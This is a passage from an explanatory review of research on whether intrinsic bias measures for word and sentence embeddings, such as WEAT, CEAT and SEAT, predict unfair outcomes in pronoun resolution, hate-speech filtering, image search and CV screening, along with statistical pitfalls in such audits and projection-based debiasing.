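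The only fairly consistent link was in pronoun resolution with word2vec. The team suggested that fastText is less predictable because it builds word vectors from fragments of words. The vector for "childish" depends partly on the fragments it shares with "child", so changing one word's vector also changes the vectors of words that share its fragments. The team attributed the positive result for migrants to noise, since they had fewer sets of Spanish vectors.

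The result for English hate speech combines two opposite patterns. Higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps when the team moved the finished vectors, but with smaller gaps when it removed sentences from the training text. A rise in WEAT could therefore accompany either a fairer or a less fair filter, depending on which method the team used.

Even before any adjustment, vectors made from the same tweets gave different results depending on the algorithm. With fastText, the English filter's precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

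Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to judge whether they have made a system fairer, though they still consider it a good way to describe bias in human writing. Their results don't explain why the link is missing. The test and the task may involve different stereotypes, or one of the measures may be too noisy to show a real link. A system may also learn most of its bias from its labelled examples, whatever the vectors contain.

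### The same experiment with words from the task

Katô and Miyao tested for mismatched stereotypes in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They pointed out that the maths and arts test concerns school subjects while WinoBias concerns jobs, so a set of vectors could link men with algebra without linking them with plumbing.

They therefore took the test words from each task. For WinoBias, the target sets were its stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attribute sets were "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words much more common in tweets with one label than in the tweets as a whole, then chose suitable ones by hand. They trained 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias, more than twice as many as in the earlier experiments.

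The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1. The harder WinoBias sentences require knowledge of the world to work out whom the pronoun refers to. In the easier ones, grammar is enough, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient".

| Task | Vectors | Words from the task | 2017 word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, harder sentences | word2vec | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
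| Pronouns, harder sentences | fastText | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Pronouns, easier sentences | word2vec | 0.90 to 0.91 | −0.16 to −0.09 |
| Pronouns, easier sentences | fastText | 0.88 to 0.89 | −0.22 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, gender | fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
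| Hate speech, race | fastText | −0.23 to 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For pronoun resolution, this is strong evidence that mismatched stereotypes caused the lack of correlation. WinoBias is precise enough to show a link, and fastText does as well as word2vec once the words match. Katô and Miyao also failed to reproduce the one positive result of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, finding correlations close to zero with the 2017 lists and word2vec.

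However, the same word lists determined both which words they tested and which vectors they pushed. When they used words from WinoBias, they pushed "physician" towards or away from "he", measured the distance between the two, and then gave the vectors to a system that had to connect "physician" with "he". A strong correlation under these conditions doesn't show that WEAT could rank vectors that different companies had trained independently.

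The system was also unfair when the WEAT score was zero. It still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotyped and reversed sentences, roughly the gap between men and women in the invented hate-speech filter. The system had also learned from OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which people have marked what each pronoun refers to, and it could have picked up the bias there if those texts link more men than women with certain jobs. Katô and Miyao didn't test this, but they advise against using WEAT in place of WinoBias because WEAT could hide such a gap.

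They also tried a score based on a small classifier, which learns to separate the two attribute sets and then classifies the target words. The score's correlations with the WinoBias gaps were 0.56 to 0.67, but systems with similar scores had very different gaps.

#### Why hate speech is different

If a filter links words typical of African American English with hate, it will flag more tweets written that way, catching more hateful ones but also removing more harmless ones. Recall rises for those tweets while precision falls, and F1 may hardly change. A higher bias score should therefore go with opposite changes in the recall and precision gaps between those tweets and others.

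Katô and Miyao thought their results fit this prediction poorly because the correlations were small. Of the 12 that used words from the task, only one had a p-value below 0.05. But all eight correlations with precision and recall were in the predicted direction. These eight are not independent, since each filter contributes to both measures, so they are only slight evidence of a weak link.

The task probably explains most of the difference. In WinoBias, the system must connect a pronoun with one of two occupations, which is close to what WEAT measures. A hate speech filter learns from labelled tweets how to weigh whole phrases, which a list of single words can't capture. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, for instance when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. Noise may also contribute to the weak racial results, because Katô and Miyao used software to guess from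 each tweet's wording whether it sounded White or African American.

### Models that adapt words to their context

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same link in 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The study didn't try to make the models more or less biased, so it bears more directly on whether a score can help someone choose between existing models.

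They used CEAT, the version of the test that samples natural sentences, and compared its scores with two kinds of model behaviour. They fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and measured how unequally each flagged harmless text about different groups. They also had models finish sentences from Wikipedia and used other software to rate the completions for toxicity and sentiment.

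CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words, which don't quite match toxicity. The team recalculated CEAT with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from one of the task datasets. The table shows the correlations before and after this change.

| Task | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
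| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose, and the average of all nine went from 0.11 to 0.39. This again suggests that mismatched concepts are part of the problem, but most of the correlations remained weak. The sample was also small, with 19 models, only 12 of which were suitable for generating text. To be significant at the 0.05 level, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 with 12 models and about 0.46 with 19. Only two of the nine new correlations pass those thresholds.

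Cao and colleagues found similar small improvements with StereoSet, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to sentences that contradict the stereotype. StereoSet's correlation with stereotypes in generated text about race rose from −0.18 to 0.08 when both measures covered the same racial groups, and to 0.02 when both used similar sentences. Neither result was significant.

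The comparison also ignores the direction of the bias, because the team calculated only how much each model's scores varied between groups. If a model's vectors placed women closer to toxic words but its generated text was more toxic about men, both measures would show high variation and count as agreeing.

#### How much of the problem is noise?

Cao and colleagues also showed how easily measures of behaviour can change. They had GPT-2 complete five prompts 100 times each at two settings of its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. At the higher setting, the share of sentences rated negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%, although the model and its embeddings were the same. Some of the prompts about religion were themselves toxic, and when the team removed the most extreme ones, the correlation between CEAT and sentiment went from −0.42 to 0.11.

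Noise of this kind weakens any correlation. If two scores have random errors unrelated to each other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each score's variation that are not error. If the true correlation were 0.8 and half the variation in each score were error, researchers would see a correlation of only 0.4.

Association scores for contextual models may well be this noisy. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT with 20 random selections of occupations and several supposedly neutral templates. If the templates were neutral, their scores should rank the selections similarly from most to least biased. With the vector of BERT's sentence marker, scores from "This is the …" had correlations between −0.33 and 0.67 with scores from the ten other templates, two of which were deliberately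 not neutral. With the inserted word's own vector, scores from the same template had correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 with scores from seven similar templates. Choosing a better vector can therefore remove some of the noise.

Delobelle and colleagues then compared several internal measures of bias with three measures of behaviour in five models. Two of the behavioural measures concerned pronoun resolution. The third, Bias in Bios, compares a system's recall for men and women when it guesses their occupations from short biographies. The researchers found "no tangible evidence" that internal bias was related to bias in the tasks.

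Most of the correlations with Bias in Bios were negative, some strongly so. Delobelle and colleagues expected this because a higher Bias in Bios score means more bias. But a higher SEAT score normally means more bias as well, so a negative correlation would mean that models with stronger associations treated men and women more equally. The study compared five models, and with five independent points even a correlation of 0.87 is not significant at the 0.05 level. The study is better evidence that the scores are noisy than that they have no link to unequal performance.

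### The same measure on different sentences

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov isolated the effect of the test material. They repeated an experiment from their earlier study with Goldfarb-Tarrant, using models fine-tuned on Bias in Bios. Some models were trained on the original biographies, some on versions with equal numbers of men and women in each job, and some on biographies without words such as "he" and "she".

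The internal measure was how easily a small classifier could recover a person's gender from the model's vectors, not a WEAT score. In the earlier study, the three researchers calculated it from the biographies, and it explained 57% of the variation in one measure of unequal performance (r² = 0.567). When Orgad and Belinkov calculated it from WinoBias sentences instead, it explained 2.5% (r² = 0.025). The correlation also disappeared for all the other performance measures on this task.

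The models, the formula and the performance scores stayed the same, so the change of sentences must explain the drop. A model that has learned to ignore gender in biographies may still represent it clearly in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. This supports the explanation that the test material was mismatched, an explanation that applies to any internal measure that depends on sentences, including SEAT and CEAT. It doesn't show that SEAT or CEAT would predict performance if they used the biographies, because measuring the amount of information about gender is different from measuring a stereotyped association.

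Results can also differ between tasks even when the material matches. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), which first reported the strong correlation, found different patterns in occupation prediction and pronoun resolution.

#### When the test set creates the gap

The performance measures also depend on the test data. Suppose a system recognises 80% of nurses and wrongly labels 1% of other people as nurses, with the same rates for women and men. The test set has 100 female nurses, 10 male nurses, and 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not nurses.

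- Women: 80 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so precision is 80/90 = 0.89
- Men: 8 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so precision is 8/18 = 0.44

The system treats men and women identically, but the precision gap between them is 0.45. The gap would disappear if there were equal numbers of male and female nurses. Recall is 0.80 for both groups regardless of the ratio of male to female nurses.

Orgad and Belinkov found this sensitivity in a real system. They compared each occupation's precision gap with the share of women in that occupation in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set but −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. For the recall gap, the correlation hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75. Precision gaps from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and an association score could appear to predict a gap on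 one test set but not on another.

### What a system learns from its examples

Fine-tuning can add biases that no earlier score could have detected, so matching and noise can't explain everything. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, found only a weak correlation between internal scores and bias in tasks for models like BERT. They traced this to social biases in the training examples and in the labels people had given them. Debiased models relearned bias during fine-tuning, which is the most direct evidence that the task data matter.

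Two hate-speech filters built from the same model will differ in how they treat Black users if one learns from labels by people who often mistake African American English for abuse and the other learns from more careful labels. The original model has only one association score, so the score cannot predict which filter is fairer, however much the test is improved.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) go further in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, arguing that nobody should expect a correlation. They use a thought experiment to show that a model's associations and its fairness can be completely independent, and they report no correlation between the two in the most widely used language models. For example, a model could link women with family and still summarise men's and women's medical notes equally well. However, the WinoBias results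 show that the two are not independent in every task.

### Stronger correlations in newer models

More recent research has moved from fine-tuning to prompting, in which the user gives a model written instructions without changing its parameters. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* describes the evidence as mixed, with weak links in some studies of fine-tuning and stronger links in studies of prompting.

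Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found some of the strongest links. They tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this first from the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers, then from its replies to a multiple-choice question. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a separate question-answering task, the correlations ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

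These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because Sivakumar and colleagues compared two ways of getting an answer to the same sentences, neither of which involves cosine similarity. The correlation is also between occupations within one model. It shows that a model which favours men as carpenters before prompting still does so afterwards, but not that the most biased model before prompting will be the most biased in use. Of the four models, Llama 3 8B had the highest average bias before prompting (37%) but the second lowest (26%) when the prompt included worked examples.

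A correlation also does not measure the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, adding worked examples to the prompt halved the average bias from 22% to 11%, but the pattern across occupations stayed nearly the same. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, so the model is not trained on new labelled data that could teach it a different pattern. This fits the idea that task data weaken the link in fine-tuned systems, though Sivakumar and colleagues did not compare prompting with fine-tuning.

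Jeliński and colleagues also found links between their scores and biased output in fine-tuned models, but only across versions of the same model and with a method that replaces SEAT's direct cosines.

Biased behaviour is still hard to measure, even in the latest models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests of what models write, using ten frontier models. The tests detect bias but disagree about which models are more biased, so an internal score that matched one test's ranking would not match another's.

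## Do scores predict results when a system decides by similarity?

Scores predict results much more strongly when a system decides by similarity than when it is trained for a task. When a program chooses photographs or CVs by cosine similarity, its decisions and its association scores come from the same cosines, so some correlation is unavoidable and the correlation is less informative than it looks. Whether a difference in cosine changes who gets chosen also depends partly on how close together the other candidates' scores are.

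### Searching, labelling and matching

In an image search that uses CLIP, a program computes a vector for every photograph in advance. When a user types "a doctor at work", it computes a vector for the phrase and shows the photographs whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. In zero-shot labelling, the program compares one photograph with a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and picks the closest caption. Matching CVs to jobs works like image search, with a job description as the query.

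*Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) tested image search with captions that contained no gendered words. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that about 64% of the pictures CLIP returned in one of these tests showed men. A search with no preference would return the same share if 64% of the people in the collection were men, so the figure has to be compared with a baseline. One common measure, skew, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a group's actual share of the results and a desired share, which someone has to choose first. If half the results for "engineer" should show women and only 10% do, the skew is ln(0.10/0.50), or −1.61.

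*Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) shows how a constant offset in the cosines can decide the labels. With photographs of whole faces, one version of CLIP labelled 97.6% of men and 93.7% of women correctly. With only the area around the eyes, it labelled 98.8% of men correctly but only 54.9% of women. The program chose "male" whenever the male caption had the higher cosine, so the cut-off for the difference between the two cosines was zero. Moving the cut-off changed the results to 82.5% for men and 87.6% for women. An effect size (d) that compared the men's and women's photographs would not detect this problem, because adding the same amount to every association leaves d unchanged.

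Recruitment systems often use cosine similarity only to choose which candidates or jobs reach the next stage. *Synapse* (2026) describes a system that picks the 25 closest of about 120,000 job postings for a CV, then re-ranks them by other means. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a similar process in LinkedIn's job search, where embeddings produce a broad pool of jobs and a small language model ranks them. Improving the second stage can't help candidates or jobs that the first stage leaves out.

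Cosine similarity also lets a close match on one criterion make up for a poor match on an unrelated one. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn user looking for "a fintech founder in Berlin who worked in payments". Someone who fits the rest of the description perfectly but lives in Madrid could outrank someone who meets every condition less obviously. An applicant's name also contributes to the total, even though the recruiter didn't include it in the search.

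### What a cosine gap of 0.01 can do

Suppose a program shortlists the ten applicants whose CVs are most similar to a job description, and a researcher submits the same CV under two names. The CV's cosine similarity to the job description is 0.706 with the first name and 0.696 with the second. The table gives invented scores for the other applicants near the cut-off in two pools.

| | Crowded pool | Spread-out pool |
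|---|---|---|
| 7th best of the others | 0.712 | 0.760 |
| 8th best | 0.708 | 0.740 |
| 9th best | 0.704 | 0.720 |
| 10th best | 0.701 | 0.690 |
| 11th best | 0.699 | 0.650 |
| 12th best | 0.695 | 0.620 |
| **Rank of the CV with the first name** | 9th | 10th |
| **Rank of the CV with the second name** | 12th | 10th |

The second name changes the result only in the crowded pool, where the applicant loses a place on the shortlist. A CV makes the shortlist if it scores higher than the tenth-best of the other applicants, so a gap of 0.01 between the two names matters only when the higher score is above that cutoff by less than 0.01. Very strong and very weak applicants get the same result under either name.

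The gap also has to be judged against the model's usual range of scores. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that CVs from the same occupation as a job description scored only 0.0437 higher on average than CVs from other occupations. In the models tested, a gap of 0.01 is almost a quarter of that difference.

### Association scores and search results in three encoders

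*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared association scores with search results in two sizes of CLIP and in BLIP-2, another image-text encoder. The researchers used portraits of Asian, Black and White men and women from the Chicago Face Database. To get 1,000 images of each group, they used an image generator to blend pairs of portraits from the same group.

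Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They took the 1,000 images of one group, such as Black women.
2. They scored each image with the single-category test, using the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words from a list of about 20,000 that people had rated for pleasantness. Each word appeared in a sentence such as "This is the word happy".
3. They had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to each image and averaged the ratings of the words in them.
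4. They calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the average ratings across the 1,000 images.

Three other experiments changed what the model started from and what it retrieved. The table gives the average correlation in each.

| Starting item | What the model retrieves | Result measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Rated words | Average pleasantness | 0.81 |
| Phrase such as "Black woman" | Rated pictures | Average pleasantness | 0.78 |
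| Rated picture | Phrases for groups | One group's share | 0.91 |
| Rated word | Faces | One group's share | 0.78 |

The average correlation across all 114 analyses was 0.83. Of these, 42 were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 came from the four experiments in the table and averaged 0.82, so the baseline checks barely raised the overall average.

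These correlations are far higher than most correlations for systems trained on a task. Ghate and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of fine-tuning.

### Some correlation follows from the method

Suppose a face has cosines of 0.24 with "joyful", 0.22 with "kind", 0.20 with "cruel" and 0.18 with "awful". Its association score is the mean for the positive words minus the mean for the negative words, 0.23 − 0.19 = 0.04, and a search for the two closest words returns "joyful" and "kind". If the cosines were in the opposite order, the score would be −0.04 and the search would return "awful" and "cruel". The score predicts the search result in each case because both are computed from the same four cosines.

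The link is weaker in the real experiment. The score uses 50 words, while the search picks the 500 closest from about 20,000, and many of those 500 may be neutral words such as "portrait". The shared cosines therefore make a positive correlation likely, but they don't determine that it will be 0.83.

The baseline checks come close to testing a property unrelated to social groups, which would be a useful comparison. When the starting items were pictures from OASIS, a set that includes animals, objects and scenes, the correlation with the pleasantness of the retrieved words was 0.84, about the same as for faces. A strong correlation seems normal when these models match pictures to words by pleasantness, whether or not the pictures show social groups.

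Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures share an embedding space, but they argue that the relationship "is not trivial" because its strength varies by group and model. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for phrases about groups, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. The researchers suggest that the models represent Black and Asian men less consistently because the training data contain fewer mentions of them.

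The variation across groups shows that shared cosines don't determine everything. However, the correlation could be lower for Asian men because the phrases for them all had similar scores. A narrow range of scores would lower the correlation even if scores and results were related in the same way for every group.

#### A correlation within a group is not a gap between groups

The pleasantness experiments calculate each correlation within one group and one model. Suppose three images of Black women have scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and retrieve words with average ratings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If three images of White women had the same values, the correlation would be 1 in both groups and there would be no disparity. If the White women's images instead each retrieved words rated 0.2 higher, the correlation would still be 1 in both groups, but the disparity would be large.

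On a standardised scale, the groups' average association scores were −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, 0.44 for White men, 0.45 for White women and 1.21 for Asian women. These differences and the correlations make it likely that searches starting from images of Black women return less pleasant words. Comparing the average pleasantness ratings of the words retrieved for each group would test this directly.

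The same distinction weakens the claim by Ghate and colleagues that larger models carry over more bias. For images of White women, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. A higher correlation means that the scores order the images more like the search results do, but the results could be no more unequal than before. Two sizes of CLIP are also too few to establish a trend. Ghate and colleagues note that training data predicted association scores better than model size did in the study of 131 CLIP models.

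Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causation. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that earlier research linking CLIP's biases to zero-shot tasks did not check whether the link still holds after the embedding space is changed.

### Names on CVs

Wilson and Caliskan simulated the first stage of CV screening with 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added first names associated with Black or White men or women to the top of each CV, always with the surname Williams. They then used three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B to compare the CVs with the job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% for each job.

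Each comparison has 27 tests, one for every combination of model and occupation. The table shows how often each group was significantly more likely to be selected. In the remaining tests, the difference was not significant.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
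| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |

The last row reverses the result in the first. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black male names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as common as the Black names, the models favoured Black names more often. The first result therefore mixes the effects of race and word frequency, as do racial association tests.

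Name frequency matters more for explaining the disparity than for deciding whether it exists. If White applicants tend to have more common names and a program ranks common names higher, Black applicants lose interviews whatever the reason. The reversal means that the models don't simply prefer anyone with a White name, and that an audit's result can depend on which names the auditor picks.

The name had more influence when the CV contained less other information. With only a name and a job title, 85.2% of the gender tests found a significant difference, compared with 63% for full CVs. All these percentages are shares of tests with significant results, so they don't show the size of the gap in selection rates.

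Removing names would not remove every sign of gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, trained classifiers to predict gender from applicants' short biographies and other details. Even without names, pronouns and titles, the classifiers were right 75% to 80% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their system scores applicants with a separately trained network instead of cosine similarity, so the effect of the remaining gender information depends on the scores used to train that network.

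Training can also affect similarity rankings. *ConFit v2* (2025) reports that a program for matching CVs to jobs had a gender gap about 10% wider when its training data included gender. Of the CVs in those data where the applicant's gender was known, 72% were from men.

### From small shifts in score to places in a ranking

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured changes in score and rank. They used language models to write 100 CVs for each of five jobs, then made nine new versions of every CV by adding information about characteristics such as gender, age or disability. An embedding model ranked each version by cosine similarity.

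The average cosine changed by only 0.0013 to 0.0074, but candidates moved 4.3 to 5.3 places on average in a pool of 100. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of them crossed the line between the top ten and the rest. These percentages are small because most candidates were never near the line, but 3.2% means that about 1.6 of the ten shortlisted people lost their place. The team concludes that stable scores do not guarantee stable rankings.

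The study is better evidence of instability than of discrimination. All nine changes raised the average score slightly, and the average number of places moved doesn't distinguish rises from falls. Each comparison added the same kind of information for all 100 candidates, so an equal penalty for everyone would not have changed the ranking. None of the nine changes was an irrelevant edit, such as a different hobby, which might have moved candidates just as far. Yashwant and colleagues present the results as an illustration from a single run on invented CVs.

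Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), working at Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, generated 4,019 profiles for *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. They made 669 "twins" that differed from their originals only in grammatical gender, for example in pronouns and job titles. They then used 11 embedding models to rank each twin and its original separately against the same competitors.

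The table shows results for four models. "Overlap" is the share of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of all cases in which at least one did. "Direction" runs from −1, where every change in rank favours the masculine version, to 1, where every change favours the feminine one.

| Model | Overlap, English | Direction, English | Overlap, French | Direction, French | Average places moved, French |
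|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −0.99 | 525 |
| Qwen3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.22 | 106 |
| Arctic Embed (m) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 162 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, l) | 1.00 | −0.27 | 0.74 | −0.04 | 114 |

In English, when the rank changed, E5 almost always ranked the masculine version higher. But the average move was less than half a place, and the top ten never changed. Because such a consistent bias had no practical effect here, a high d can't establish that anyone loses a job.

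French marks gender in many job titles and adjectives, so the twins' texts differed more. With E5, when at least one version of a profile reached the top ten, the other did too in only a fifth of cases, and the masculine version nearly always ranked higher. With Arctic Embed (m), changing the gender moved a profile by 162 places on average, but neither gender had an overall advantage. These moves are still a problem for individuals who drop out of the top results, though most of the large ones happened far below the ranks a recruiter would check.

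Jouanneau and colleagues also found large changes in the top ten for some models in Spanish and German, but none in Dutch. Their test does not cover names, and only one person checked the twins, so an English overlap of 1.00 doesn't contradict the disparities that Wilson and Caliskan found.

### 290 million pairs and a p-value near zero

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, October 2026) audits six embedding models of the kind used to match people with jobs, focusing on how to tell a real difference from a statistical mistake. The main test used 99,000 biographies from Bias in Bios, covering 28 occupations. For each occupation, Yadav averaged the cosines between every man's biography and every woman's. The audit counts a lower average as more bias, because it means the model represents men and women in the same job less alike.

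The audit compared fine-tuning by binary classification, in which a model learns whether two documents belong together, with knowledge distillation, in which it learns to reproduce another model's outputs. The original E5 model had an average cosine of 0.776. Binary fine-tuning left it almost unchanged at 0.764 (p = 0.218), while distillation reduced it to 0.599. With distillation, the cosine fell in all 28 occupations, which gives the smallest p-value the test allows, 2/2²⁸ or about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

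The fall could have happened because distillation spread all the vectors further apart, rather than because gender bias increased. Two men's biographies would then also become less alike, but the measure does not compare biographies of the same gender. When Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the directions of greatest variation, the difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and sometimes reversed.

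The audit therefore uses a second test, StereoSet, to support its conclusion. This test measured whether a sentence's vector was closer to a stereotyped completion than to one that contradicts the stereotype. For professions, only the distilled model had a small but significant bias towards stereotypes (0.0129, compared with 0.0018 for the original). For race, only the original had a significant bias (0.0094, compared with −0.0004 for the distilled model). The evidence that distillation increases bias is mixed, and Yadav did not measure any ranking of candidates.

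With enough pairs, even a tiny difference in average cosine can be statistically significant. An early version of the analysis compared two models by pooling all the cosines between men's and women's biographies, up to about 290 million pairs. The result was a p-value near 0 for a difference of only 0.0046.

The test had treated every pair of biographies as a separate piece of evidence. But 17,000 men and 17,000 women make 289 million pairs, and each biography appears in 17,000 of them, so one unusual biography affects all 17,000.

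Suppose the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 290 million independent pairs, the standard error of their average would be 0.1/√290,000,000, or about 0.000006, so a difference of 0.0046 would be hundreds of standard errors from zero. Yadav's corrected test uses one value per occupation. If the difference between two models varied across the 28 occupations with a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error would be 0.04/√28, or about 0.0076, which is larger than the 0.0046 difference.

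The corrected test now checks whether a difference holds consistently across occupations, so it could miss a real difference confined to a few jobs. To estimate the uncertainty within one occupation, Yadav repeatedly drew random samples of biographies rather than pairs, because the biographies are the independent items.

The same caution applies to other audits. Ghate and colleagues made thousands of blended faces from about 100 portraits per group, so their 1,000 images are not 1,000 separate people. Wilson and Caliskan had only 20 CVs for secondary school teachers. They put 80 names on each, which made 1,600 documents, and selected the closest 10%, or 160. Their significance test counts each selected document separately, although the same 80 names recur on every CV and for every job. To find out whether a result holds for Black and White applicants in general, an auditor needs more names,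 not just more CVs or job descriptions.

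## Does changing the representation change the outcome?

Changing the representation sometimes changes the outcome. Lowering a bias score often has little effect on a system's decisions, because the system can use related information elsewhere in the vectors or learn the same pattern from its task data. Removing the information a system relies on has had larger effects, and in one set of hiring experiments it nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps.

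### Why a correlation leaves the cause open

Suppose that systems whose vectors place "surgeon" closer to "he" also fail more often to recognise women as surgeons. Several causal paths could produce this pattern:

- Web text links "surgeon" with "he", the vectors absorb the link, and the system uses it to decide. Removing the link would then help women.
- The same stereotypes appear in the web text and in the task's labelled examples. The vectors learn them from the text and the system learns them from the examples, so correcting the vectors would change nothing.
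- Web text also places "surgeon" near words such as "captain", which have male associations of their own. If the system relies on these neighbours, removing the link with "he" would lower the score but leave the decisions alone.

More than one path can operate at once, so researchers who change the vectors also need to know whether they removed all of the information or only the part that a test measures.

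### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the best-known correction for word vectors in 2016. Their method, projection, finds a direction that separates male words from female words and removes each word's component along it. For a word vector w and a direction g of length 1, the corrected vector is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Suppose "he" is at (2, 1), "she" is at (−2, 1) and "nurse" is at (−3, 4).

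1. The difference between "he" and "she" is (4, 0), so the gender direction g is (1, 0).
2. "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.89 with "she" and −0.18 with "he".
3. The component of "nurse" along g is −3. Removing it moves "nurse" to (0, 4).
4. "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.45 with both words.

Researchers exempt words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", so they need a list of these words first.

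Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection gives the same result as training on balanced text. Text is balanced if every other word has equally strong links with both words in each pair on the researcher's list, such as "man" and "woman".

The proof relies on word2vec and GloVe implicitly compressing a table of how strongly each word is linked to every other. They model each entry as the dot product of one word's main vector and the other word's vector as a neighbour. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, and the neighbour vectors are rescaled copies of the main ones, then "nurse" is linked equally to "man" and "woman" exactly when the dot product of its vector with the difference between their vectors is zero. Projection makes that dot product zero for every listed pair, so the table rebuilt from the corrected vectors is balanced.

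Real vectors reproduce the table only approximately. The guarantee also holds only if the researcher keeps the vectors at their original lengths and removes every direction in which the listed pairs differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled the vectors to length 1 and used only the main direction, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to their version.

### Gender in the remaining vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) checked how much gender information remains after two corrections, projection and GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe trains new vectors that concentrate gender in their last entry, which the user can then drop. The table compares each set of corrected vectors with an uncorrected version.

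| Test | Projection: before → after | GN-GloVe: standard → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into the right cluster | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation with gender of neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |

In the first test, they took the 500 words that had leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, and had a program divide them into two clusters without gender labels. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy in both tests. In the third, they compared each word's original lean with the share of its nearest neighbours that had leaned male.

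They also reran the three gender tests from 2017 on the corrected vectors, and all three still gave significant results. In the maths and science tests, they replaced words such as "she" and "brother" with first names, because the corrections already handled the gendered words well.

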